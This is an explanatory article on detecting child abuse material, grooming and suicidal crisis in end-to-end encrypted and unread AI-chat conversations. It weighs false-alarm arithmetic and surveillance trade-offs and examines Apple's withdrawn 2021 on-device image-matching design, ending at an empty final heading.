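# Risk detection in encrypted and unread conversations: effectiveness and surveillance

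## What encryption hides, where detection can run, and what counts as surveillance

Since the early 2000s, online services have searched what their users send for images and videos of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A service compares the pictures passing through its computers with a list of pictures that analysts have confirmed as abuse, and reports the matches. Services have since begun to look for grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse the child sexually, and for signs that someone is in suicidal crisis. These checks need software that can read the conversation. End-to-end encryption (E2EE), which several of the most popular messaging apps now use by default, prevents the service from doing so because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Governments, child-protection charities and cryptographers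 disagree about whether anything can replace the lost checks without monitoring everyone's private messages.

### One message, from phone to phone

Suppose someone sends a friend a photo and a line of text. Both are readable on the sender's phone. Without end-to-end encryption, the app encrypts them on the way to the company's server, so no one can read them on a café's Wi-Fi or the phone network. The server decrypts the message with a key the company holds, and the company can then search it, store it or hand it to the police. The server encrypts the message again before sending it to the recipient's phone, which decrypts and displays it.

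With end-to-end encryption, the company has no key, so its server passes along data it cannot open. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, sets three conditions for the term. Anyone between the two devices, including the company, must be unable to distinguish the content from random data. The recipient must be able to tell if anyone altered the message on the way. Each side must also be able to confirm who the other is. The content is still readable on the sender's and recipient's devices.

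The company also keeps some metadata, which is data about a conversation other than its content, such as who wrote to whom, when, how often and how much. WhatsApp, with three billion users, cannot read personal messages, but it does have every group's membership, name, picture and description. It keeps no general log of who messages whom, though it can look this up after identifying a problem such as spam. WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* also lists the time a person last used the app, the phone model, the mobile network and the battery level. Other apps hold far less. When a US grand jury demanded records on 37 phone numbers from the messaging app Signal, it asked only for the dates and times when each account was created and last connected. Signal had data to hand over for six of the numbers (Signal, 2026). A detection method that runs on WhatsApp's metadata might therefore have no data to use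 on Signal, although both apps encrypt content end to end.

End-to-end encryption may also cover only some of the chats in an app. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, receives whatever people write to the Meta AI chatbot in WhatsApp, and WhatsApp does not consider a chat with a business end-to-end encrypted if the business stores its messages with Meta.

### How software recognises what it is looking for

Once software can read the photo, the older way to recognise it is by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes the image or saves it in another format, so software can catch near-copies by comparing it with a list of fingerprints. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known example. The service needs to hold only the fingerprints, which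 matters because possessing the images is a crime in many countries.

The other tool is a classifier, a model that scores how likely content or behaviour is to belong to a target class. Developers train it on examples of the target and on harmless examples, then choose a score above which an item counts as a hit. A classifier can detect a picture that is not on any list, and it can work on text and video, but it makes more mistakes. In the literature that Scheffler and Mayer surveyed, machine-learning methods typically flagged between 1 and 10 per cent of harmless items, while estimates for perceptual hashes ranged from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million. The number of false alarms in practice depends on how rare the harm is.

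Hashing works for known CSAM, meaning material that analysts have confirmed and whose fingerprint is on a shared list. New CSAM isn't on any list, so only a classifier or a person can find it, and it may be the only trace of ongoing abuse.

Grooming can happen without any illegal image. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) describes how an offender contacts a child online, persuades the child to meet or to send explicit images, and often then blackmails the child for more extreme ones. (Levy was technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson was technical director for codebreaking at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency; they wrote in their own names.) Some offenders also send a child existing abuse images to win trust, so image matching can occasionally expose grooming. Usually, though, the evidence is in how the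 conversation develops, and software has to judge text in which tone and sarcasm mislead even human readers.

In a suicidal crisis, the person in danger is often the one typing, and a good outcome is that somebody helps them. There is no offender to catch or forbidden file to find.

Even when a detector correctly flags a picture or video, the right response may be unclear. Levy and Robinson separate seven patterns of harm, and several of them can produce the same kind of hit. Two teenagers may willingly swap nude pictures of themselves, which is illegal. People with no sexual interest in children pass on an abuse video in disgust or as a sick joke, and such viral sharing seems to account for many of the reports that US services file. Offenders trade collections with one another. The teenagers need a very different response from the offenders.

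### Four places where detection can run

When a service can read content, detection runs on its server. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The provider chooses a perceptual hash and gives it to a curator of confirmed abuse material, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also receives providers' reports of suspected abuse and passes them to police. The curator returns a list of fingerprints. The server checks every upload against the list, human reviewers may look at the suspected matches, and the provider reports the confirmed ones. Working on a server lets the provider keep its methods secret, run large models and compare many accounts at once, which is how spam filters learn. End-to-end encryption prevents any detection on the server that depends on reading content.

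The second place detection can run is the user's device, where content is readable before encryption and after decryption. Checking it there is called client-side scanning. The routine barely changes, except that the phone needs access to the list. The list can come with a software update, or the phone can send a disguised query to a server using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other their lists.

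Designs also differ a great deal in what happens after a match. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that maintains a list of confirmed child sexual abuse material, wants the app simply to refuse to send the file. Under its scheme, set out in *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025), neither the platform nor any outsider sees the message. Levy and Robinson suggest a language model on the phone that watches for grooming, warns the child and encourages them to report the conversation. Other designs alert a parent, or send the match to the company, which may pass it to the police. Apple's 2021 design for matching images on the phone, which the company later withdrew, took this last approach.

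Metadata is the third place where detection can run. A new account that contacts many accounts apparently belonging to children, most of which reject it, looks like an adult searching for a victim, though Levy and Robinson point out that it could equally be a spammer. They accept that closing such an account quickly may prevent harm, but doubt that metadata can do much more, because it gives police only a suspicion without evidence, which is not enough to justify surveillance or arrest. Group information is more clearly useful, and WhatsApp uses groups' names, descriptions and pictures to identify and ban those it suspects of sharing CSAM.

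Last, someone in the conversation can report it. The recipient already has a readable copy, so reporting doesn't require bypassing the encryption. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, a report sends the company the last five messages from the reported person or group, with the sender's or group's ID, the time and the type of message, and the reported person is not notified. Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger* says that reports from encrypted chats forward recent messages in a similar way. This method depends on someone choosing to report. Two offenders trading images will not, and a child whom an adult has won over or frightened may not either.

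### Conversations that no person reads

When someone writes to an AI chat service such as ChatGPT, the company's computers, not another person, receive the text and must process it in readable form to answer. The company could read all of it, but in practice its staff look at very little. Most of these chats are unread conversations, meaning that software may process them in readable form but no person at the service looks at them.

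Encryption makes it impossible for a service to read a conversation, whereas an unread conversation stays unread only until the company's rules and software select it for review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI makes that selection. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching, analyse what users write and how they behave. If these systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff read the exchange and its context. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In rare cases, when a teenager is in acute distress, it may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, without sharing the conversation itself.

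More than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate from OpenAI's own data reported in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a trusted contact, a person the service can connect them with in a crisis. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI ruled out referring self-harm cases to the police at that time because it considered these exchanges uniquely private. The same software could have flagged those users either way, so how exposed they were depended on whom the company chose to tell.

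### Two yardsticks

*Outside Looking In* (2022), a review of moderation methods for encrypted services, assesses proposals against the privacy and security guarantees that encryption gives users. This test is necessary, but a method could pass it without detecting any risks, so effectiveness and surveillance need separate measures.

An effective method has adequate recall, the share of items in the target class that it flags, and adequate precision, the share of flagged items that belong to that class. It also has to keep working when people try to avoid it, which depends as much on whom it targets as on the technique. Offenders who trade images can switch to a modified app that skips the check. Levy and Robinson observe that a child who is being groomed is very unlikely to do so, which makes a warning on the child's phone harder to evade than a scan on the offender's.

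Finally, detection has to lead to help or protection for someone, and the number of reports is a poor guide to whether it does. NCMEC received 29.4 million reports from around the world in 2021. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC that year, of which 20,038 went on to local police forces and started or contributed to investigations. British police also arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences that year and safeguarded more than 8,700 children, but Levy and Robinson, who give these figures, say that how many of those outcomes came from the reports cannot be determined from the data.

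Whether a method is surveillance turns on five questions.

1. Does it search everyone, without suspicion? A wiretap under a court order concerns a particular target. A check built into an app runs on every user's files, which is why Abelson and colleagues class client-side scanning as bulk surveillance. A user's report exposes only part of one conversation, and a participant chose to show it.

2. Does anything leave the device? Scheffler and Mayer speak of "full client privacy" when neither the check nor the response to it gives the service or anyone else new information, as with a spam filter that runs on the phone. Under "partial client privacy" the protection holds for every message except those in a defined class, for instance pictures that match a list. Each false alarm falls into that class as well, so some harmless messages lose their secrecy.

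3. Who learns the result? It may be the user alone, a parent, a reviewer at the company or the police. Telling a parent sounds like the mild option, but Abelson and colleagues note that most threats to children come from people in their own circle, family included.

4. Can the user see the check and switch it off? People install antivirus software and can remove it. Here effectiveness and privacy pull directly against each other, because an off switch that reassures an ordinary user is just as available to an offender.

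5. Can someone change the target without the user knowing? A fingerprint of an abuse image looks like a fingerprint of a political cartoon, and curators keep their lists secret so that offenders cannot test pictures against them. The user's phone has no easy way to verify what it is searching for. Levy and Robinson consider this fixable: child-protection organisations in several countries could maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic assurances and private audits that it holds nothing else. That would guard the list. It would not by itself guard the app, and Scheffler and Mayer warn that a small change of code can make a check that tells no one into a check that reports to the server.

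How much each question matters depends on what one thinks privacy is. On one view, people lose privacy only when someone learns something about them. If a phone compares a fingerprint with a list, finds no match and sends no report, its owner has lost no privacy on this view. The IWF argues similarly that blocking known abuse images can be as unobtrusive as scanning for viruses and need not intrude on anyone's privacy.

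The opposing view is that the search itself is the intrusion, whatever it finds. Abelson and colleagues are fourteen security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. They reject the comparison with virus scanners, which work for the phone's owner, because client-side scanning works against the owner. They say their objections apply no matter whom the system notifies.

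The two camps can agree that a scan which sends private pictures to a company reduces the user's privacy, and then argue about whether protecting children justifies it. They disagree about how much privacy, if any, a user loses to a block that runs on every phone and reports to no one. If privacy depends on what others learn, the second and third questions nearly settle the matter, and such a block does very well. But the block fails the first question if the search itself is wrong, and a user who can neither switch it off nor find out what it looks for has two further grounds for complaint.

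## How false alarms depend on how rare the harm is

The share of a detector's hits that are false alarms depends on both how accurate the detector is and how rare the harm is, and rarity often matters more.

Three quantities go into the calculation. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all messages, images or people that really belong to the target class. Recall, *r*, is the share of that class that the detector flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision, the share of flags that are right, then follows from Bayes' theorem:

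$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here *rb* is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged, and *f*(1 − *b*) is the share that are harmless but flagged. If one item in a million is harmful, *rb* cannot exceed one in a million, however good the detector is. Nearly all items are harmless, so *f*(1 − *b*) is almost equal to *f*, the false positive rate. Most flags will therefore be wrong unless *f* is also around one in a million or lower.

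### Abuse images among billions of harmless ones

In 2024 Microsoft scanned more than 9.6 billion images and videos on its communications services and identified about 26,000 as CSAM. That is 0.00027 per cent, or about 2,700 in every billion. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a report on voluntary scanning in the EU, gives the same ratio for 2023.

Suppose a detector with 90 per cent recall searches a billion such items and finds about 2,400 of the 2,700 abuse images. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it also flags about a million harmless items, so its precision is about 0.24 per cent, or about 400 false alarms for every abuse image found. With a rate of 1 in a million, there are only about 1,000 false alarms, and precision rises to about 71 per cent. Better recall hardly helps, since finding all 2,700 images would raise precision at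 the higher false positive rate only from 0.24 to 0.27 per cent.

Microsoft's base rate is a lower bound because it includes only what the company found. Microsoft's software matches only known material, so it misses new material and copies altered enough to avoid a match. If the services really carried ten times as much, precision would be about 2.4 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and 96 per cent at 1 in a million. Even then, nearly all of the weaker detector's alerts would be false.

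Base rates also differ between services. LinkedIn found one abuse image among more than 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024, according to the European Commission. One image is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the rate is roughly right, the detector that is 71 per cent precise on Microsoft's services would be less than 4 per cent precise on LinkedIn.

A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the detector was searching. The Commission's report repeats a claim by Thorn, a US child-protection organisation that makes detection software, that its classifier can reach 99 per cent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". If recall is 90 per cent, those two figures are consistent only when about one item in ten is abuse material. That may be true of a test set, but among Microsoft's items a 0.1 per cent false positive rate gives the 0.24 per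 cent precision calculated above.

The same arithmetic explains much of a public dispute. In 2023 a group of scientists wrote to EU lawmakers that scanning the messages on a single app would produce millions of errors a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in its *EU academic letter response*, asked what the estimate was based on and pointed out that critics had said the same of PhotoDNA, yet "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". Both sides can be right, because different kinds of system can have very different error rates. If a matching system such as PhotoDNA errs once in a million items, it makes about 1,000 mistakes per billion. A classifier looking for new images or for grooming might err once in 1,000 items, which would mean a million mistakes per billion. PhotoDNA's record is therefore good evidence about matching known images but weak evidence about classifiers.

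### A commoner target, and where to set the bar

Signs of suicidal crisis are far more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figure considerably.

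Among a million users, 0.15 per cent is 1,500 people. A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag 1,350 of them, along with nearly 10,000 others, for a precision of about 12 per cent. Its false positive rate is ten times that of the weaker image detector, yet it is about fifty times as precise, only because its target is less rare.

The operator can trade false alarms for missed cases, or the reverse, by changing the threshold, which is the score at which the classifier flags someone. Suppose the scores of people in crisis and of everyone else form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until half the flags are correct would reduce false alarms from about 10,000 to about 1,050 per million users. But recall would fall from 90 to about 70 per cent, so the software would miss about 450 people in crisis instead of 150. With the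 same two curves and Microsoft's base rate for abuse images, a classifier would have to miss about 93 per cent of those images for half its flags to be correct.

Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed detection depends on what the classifier is used for. In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review), Vera Wilde describes experimental classifiers that German prosecutors tested for sorting material already seized from suspects. The developers accepted false positive rates of 5 to 7 per cent because overlooking evidence would be worse.

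Rescaling the scores doesn't remove the trade-off. A developer can adjust a classifier so that a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of harm, but if everyone stays in the same order, the possible cut-offs still divide them in the same ways. Pollanen (2026) proves this in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a paper on tools that US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial.

Pollanen measures a tool by its likelihood ratio, *r*/*f*, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a true case than a harmless one. For half the flags to be right, this ratio must equal the number of harmless items for each harmful one, which is about 670 for OpenAI's users and about 370,000 for Microsoft's images and videos. The crisis detector in the example has a ratio of 90. Only better evidence about each case can raise the ratio without lowering recall.

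### Waiting for several matches

A service can also wait until an account has several matches before doing anything. Apple (2021) planned to wait for about 30. Consider an account with 10,000 harmless photos and a false match rate of 1 in a million. The average number of false matches on such an account, λ, is 0.01. If each photo's chance of matching is independent of the others, the number of false matches follows a Poisson distribution:

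$$P(k \text{ false matches}) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

About 1 per cent of these accounts have a false match, but only about 1 in 6 million have three. The table compares this case with a larger photo library and with a library full of near-duplicates.

| False matches on the account | 10,000 unrelated photos | 100,000 unrelated photos | 10,000 photos in sets of ten that share a fingerprint |
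|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

Three false matches are nearly a thousand times as likely in a photo library ten times as large, so a careful designer sets the threshold for the largest libraries. Apple did this, and Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* calls the procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody deliberately makes harmless pictures that match.

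The last column shows why independence matters. People take ten pictures of the same birthday cake, and Open Privacy's analysis of Apple's design, *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI*, points out that a perceptual hash is meant to give similar pictures the same fingerprint. If one of the ten matches falsely, the other nine may too. When false matches arrive ten at a time, the average per account is still 0.01, but three or more matches are about 6,000 times as likely as when matches are independent. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) describes the general effect, in which correlation makes large counts more common without changing the average.

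A service can avoid the birthday cake problem by counting each fingerprint only once, but some kinds of picture are still unusually prone to false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found that unaltered photos of different people's faces share fingerprints far more often than theory predicts. Someone whose photos are ten times as likely as average to match falsely is in the same position as the owner of 100,000 photos in the table. The same problem affects text. If a grooming classifier wrongly flags two adults' jokes, the adults will probably joke the same way again, so a second flag on their conversation adds little evidence.

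Adding up many weak signals, as a metadata system might, can also produce more false alarms than expected. In an example from Pollanen, a system checks 1,000 attributes of each person and flags anyone who matches at least 15. Each attribute matches 0.5 per cent of innocent people, so an innocent person matches five on average, and the system would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is only about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but the system accepts any combination of 15.

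Requiring several matches lowers recall too. Someone with two known abuse images never reaches a threshold of three. A detector that recognises 90 per cent of known images would catch a person with exactly three of them about 73 per cent of the time. People with large collections remain easy to catch, so the method is much better at finding collectors than at finding someone who sends a single picture to a child.

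### Searching only suspects

Doctors usually test people who have symptoms. A positive result is more likely to be correct for them than for someone picked at random, because the disease is more common among them. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives this as the reason doctors don't screen whole populations for rare diseases. Searching only suspects likewise makes a positive result more likely to be correct. If 1 in 100 of the items searched is abuse material, a detector with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is about 90 per cent precise. The same detector's precision among Microsoft's items was 0.24 per cent.

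For this reason, the scientists who wrote to the EU lawmakers wanted scanning limited to narrow, targeted cases. Targeting also avoids the complaint that a service searches everyone without suspicion, but it cannot find offenders whom nobody suspects. If the suspects include 30 per cent of all offenders, a detector with 90 per cent recall finds at most 27 per cent of all offenders. Supporters of general scanning can fairly say that many children are abused by people who have never attracted attention.

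Choosing the suspects also produces false alarms. Searching only suspects helps less if the suspicion and the search rely on similar evidence. For example, a service that picks out accounts because they share a lot of legal pornography will then search the harmless pictures that an image classifier is most likely to get wrong.

### What a flag sets off

The precision needed depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with the good a correct flag does. If a correct flag does good *B* and a false alarm does harm *C*, acting on flags does more good than harm when precision is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). Precision of 1 per cent is enough if *C* is a hundredth of *B*, but it must be above 50 per cent if the two are equal.

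About 12 per cent of the crisis detector's flags are correct, so it raises about seven false alarms for each person it correctly identifies. That may be acceptable if a flag only makes the phone or chatbot show a helpline number, although people who see the number too often may ignore it or stop confiding. If a flag sends the police to someone's home, seven wrong visits for every right one would be very hard to defend.

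Human reviewers can discard most false alarms before anyone reports them, but they have to look at innocent people's private pictures or conversations to do so, and there may be too many alarms to check. WhatsApp users were already uploading 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017, according to Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, that would mean 4.5 million false alarms a day. If each took a minute to check, checking them all would take more than 9,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At 1 in a million, about ten people could do it. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) argues that a system shouldn't count as technically feasible if it makes more errors than the police can process.

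Police can keep people's data even after finding that a report about them was mistaken. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020 and found that 471 were not child abuse material. They still kept the email addresses, screen names and IP addresses of the people concerned, according to Techdirt's *Breaking Encryption To Aid Client-Side Scanning Isn’t The Solution*.

Software can also correctly detect abuse material but flag an innocent person. Wilde reports that in 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations into people who had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. A prosecutor had to read every referral before dropping it. A more accurate image detector would not have prevented these referrals, because the software had identified the material correctly.

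## Apple's 2021 design for matching images on the phone, and why it was withdrawn

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known abuse images among the photos that American users uploaded to iCloud Photos. Other companies ran such searches on their own servers, where they could read every picture. Apple planned to have the user's phone compare the images, and to learn about matches only once an account had more than about 30. It never switched the system on, but it published the protocol, a security proof and a threat model. Outsiders could therefore study the design far more closely than Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which Abelson and colleagues note is available only under a nondisclosure agreement.

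### Comparing a photo with a list the phone cannot read

Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its fingerprint with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. A neural network first turns the picture into a row of numbers. Apple trained the network on pairs of images so that a picture and an altered copy give nearly the same numbers, while different pictures give numbers that are far apart. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes a second step, which reduces these numbers to a string of bits. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a colour photo and its black-and-white version get the same string. NeuralHash tests only whether two files show the same picture, so it cannot recognise abuse.

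Apple had no abuse images of its own, so it would have received fingerprints of them from NCMEC and similar bodies. It planned to ship the list of fingerprints inside the phone's operating system, in a form the phone could not read. A readable list would help offenders. Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that it would also let a prankster make harmless pictures that matched the list and send them to an enemy.

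The phone had to compare its photo with a list it could not see, and Apple had to learn the result without seeing the photo's fingerprint. Private set intersection makes this possible. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the arithmetic, which uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

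Apple picks a secret number α and publishes the point *L* = α*G*, where *G* is a standard starting point. It converts each fingerprint *x* on the list into a point *H*(*x*), multiplies that by α, and stores the result in a table, at one of two positions that *x* determines. Apple fills the empty positions with random points, which the phone cannot distinguish from the real entries.

A photo with fingerprint *y* also has two positions in the table, and the phone looks up both. Let *P* be the point it finds at one of them. The phone picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

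$$Q = \beta H(y) + \gamma G \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = \beta P + \gamma L$$

It turns *S* into an encryption key, locks a small data packet called a safety voucher with it, and sends Apple the voucher and *Q*, but not *S*. Apple multiplies *Q* by its secret number:

$$\alpha Q = \beta\,\alpha H(y) + \gamma\,\alpha G = \beta\,\alpha H(y) + \gamma L$$

If the photo is on the list, one of the two table entries is *P* = α*H*(*y*), so α*Q* equals *S* and Apple has the key. Otherwise, α*Q* and *S* are unrelated and Apple cannot open the voucher. The phone does the same computation in both cases and cannot detect whether there was a match.

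### More than thirty matches

A second layer of encryption inside the voucher protects the photo's fingerprint and what Apple called a visual derivative, such as a low-resolution copy. The key to this layer is the same for all of a user's vouchers, and the phone splits it up by threshold secret sharing. It takes two points to determine a straight line, and 31 to determine a curve of degree 30. The phone hides the key in a curve of degree 30 and puts one point from the curve into each voucher. With a threshold of 30, Apple can work out the key after the 31st match and open every matching voucher it has received or will receive from that user.

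Apple could still have counted the vouchers whose outer lock opened. To keep that count from revealing the number of real matches, the phone would occasionally replace a real voucher with a dummy, which always opens but contains a random point. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) gives the example of a server that opens 95 vouchers, of which 25 are real matches and 70 are dummies. The server can't tell which vouchers are real matches or how many there are. Once there are more than 30 real matches, an algebraic test separates their points, which follow a common pattern, from the random ones.

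How much the dummies hide depends on how often phones send them, and Open Privacy complained that Apple had not explained how phones would decide when to send one. If a phone replaces one voucher in 100 with a dummy, a user with 1,000 photos sends ten dummies on average, give or take three. If 35 vouchers open, Apple can be almost certain that most are real matches. Educated Guesswork suggests that each phone could vary its own rate, which would hide more about any one user.

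Apple also held the keys to photos stored in iCloud, which were not end-to-end encrypted in 2021, so it could have looked at the ones whose vouchers opened. The cryptography restricted only what Apple could learn from the vouchers, so company policy was the only limit on what it could learn from the photos themselves.

The table shows what each party would have learned from the vouchers.

| | 30 matches or fewer | More than 30 matches |
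|---|---|---|
| The user's phone | Which vouchers are dummies, but not whether any photo matched | The same |
| Apple's servers | Which photos do not match, and which are either matches or dummies | The exact number of matches, with a fingerprint and low-resolution copy of each |
| Apple's reviewers | Nothing | The low-resolution copies, if they pass a second check |
| NCMEC, and then police | Nothing | A report, if the reviewers confirm abuse |

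Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with NCMEC's fingerprints and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one false match in a million photos, and a photo library larger than any that existed. It then set the threshold at 30 matches, which kept the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion under those assumptions. Apple described the assumed error rate as two orders of magnitude worse than the measured one, but it is about 33 times worse. Even at the assumed rate, by the Poisson formula in the previous section, an account would need nearly six million unrelated photos before its chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

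Open Privacy objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed. Apple also tested about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography, which a matching system might get wrong more often, and found no false matches. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as six in a million. Even at that rate, a threshold of 30 matches would keep a library of nearly a million unrelated photos from being flagged.

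Apple's promise about the future was weaker, because the company reserved the right to lower the threshold as long as the risk per account stayed below one in a trillion. At the error rate Apple measured, a threshold of five would have met that condition for a library of 100,000 photos.

Once an account passed the threshold, the servers would compare the low-resolution copies with the list again, using a different perceptual hash that Apple kept off the phones. This second check was meant to catch harmless pictures altered to match NeuralHash. Researchers soon showed how to make such pictures. Employees would then look at the copies. If they saw abuse, they would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC. The user could appeal.

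Apple's threat model contains much less about effectiveness. It gives no figure for recall, which several features of the design would have lowered. The system could not find new material, and it did not flag anyone with 30 known images or fewer. Some fingerprints would not fit in the table, and dummies would sometimes overwrite real matches. Bhowmick and colleagues also accept that a tampered phone can send false vouchers and so hide its matches. An offender could have avoided matching more simply by turning off iCloud Photos.

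### Who controls the list and the software

The security proofs hold whatever images are on the list. They show that Apple learns nothing from the vouchers about the content of photos not on the list, and that the phone's owner learns nothing about the list except its length. If someone added a political cartoon to the list, Apple's servers would find copies of it with the same secrecy. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a digital artwork, whose copies Apple could have traced by adding its fingerprint.

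Even if the list is legitimate, Apple could add other fingerprints by putting them in the table's empty positions, which it is supposed to fill with random points. An organisation that knows the list could certify that the table contains no other fingerprints. Decentralized Thoughts explains that standard zero-knowledge proofs would let Apple demonstrate this without disclosing any fingerprint. Bhowmick and colleagues also mention certification, but write that Apple dealt with tampering through measures outside the protocol.

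The main measure was a rule that Apple would use a fingerprint only if at least two child-protection organisations, working under different governments, had each supplied it. A government that controlled one organisation could not add a picture alone. Apple said that users would not have to trust the company, or any group of organisations from a single jurisdiction. That wording does not cover two governments acting together. The rule would also have lowered recall, since the list would have excluded any image known to only one organisation.

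Apple also promised that every phone in the world would get the same list, as part of the same signed operating system, so that it could not give a dissident's phone a different one. It would publish a checksum of each version for users to compare with the checksum on their own phones. A matching checksum proves that two lists are identical but doesn't show what is on them, so Apple offered to let auditors confirm, in a secure room on its campus, that the list was the overlap of what the organisations had sent. Neither the auditors nor Apple would see the images behind the fingerprints.

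The human reviewers were therefore the last safeguard against a corrupted list. They had to confirm that a flagged picture showed abuse, whatever the list contained, so they would not have reported someone for having a cartoon. To misuse the system secretly, a government would have had to corrupt two organisations and the reviewers as well. That is a serious obstacle, but it depends on Apple's instructions to its staff and its promise to refuse demands to search for anything other than abuse.

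Software updates are harder to guard against. Apple's code would have scanned only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but Educated Guesswork notes that nothing in the system prevented Apple from scanning photos that never left the phone. Abelson and colleagues add that one update could extend a scanner from still images to text, voice or video.

Apple controls the operating system, so defenders can reply that it could do all this without a scanner, for example by sending out an update that copies every photo to its servers. But a finished scanner makes a government's demand easier to meet and harder to refuse. When the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone in 2016, Apple argued in court that the order would force it to create software that did not exist. It could not have made that argument against an order to add entries to an existing scanner's list.

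### From the announcement to the lawsuits

Apple announced the photo search on 5 August 2021, along with a warning about nude pictures in children's messages and guidance for people who searched for abuse material. In *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Parsons (2021) called the plan "pervasive surveillance" of Apple's own devices. Five days after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier attacked the plan in *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage* (Schneier, 2021). He linked to an open letter against the project and a leaked Apple memo responding to critics, and later added news of dissent inside the company.

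Some of the anger came from confusion between the features. The message warnings used a classifier to detect nudity and could notify the parents of a child under 13, while the photo search matched images against a list and could lead to police involvement. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that the notifications could reveal a gay or transgender child's identity to hostile parents. This objection applied only to the message warnings. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, conceded that announcing the features together had been a mistake.

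The fear of government misuse did apply to the photo search. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple responded on 13 August by publishing its threat model, which included the threshold of 30 and the two-jurisdiction rule. Apple still postponed the launch on 3 September to collect advice and make improvements. That December it released a revised version of the message warnings, but not the photo search.

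In December 2022 Apple said it had abandoned the photo search. The same month it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an option that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud Photos. Apple cannot read or scan photos on its servers for users who turn it on.

Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that was campaigning for the search to return. Erik Neuenschwander, the company's head of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new ways to attack it. He also wrote that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, and to demands for searches of other content and of encrypted messages. Critics had raised this second danger in the first week, and Apple had written its threat model to answer it. Neuenschwander identified no error in the cryptography. The letter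 publicly defends a decision Apple made after a damaging controversy, so it may not give every reason.

In December 2024, a woman whose abuse images had circulated since her childhood sued Apple in federal court in California, on behalf of a group of survivors that her lawyers put at 2,680 people. She argued that Apple had announced a way to find such images but never used it or anything like it, which left the images in circulation on its service. West Virginia's attorney general filed a separate suit in state court in February 2026, accusing Apple of letting people store and share abuse material on iCloud. Apple has defended its record by pointing to its protections for children, including the nudity warnings.

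### What to compare the scanner with

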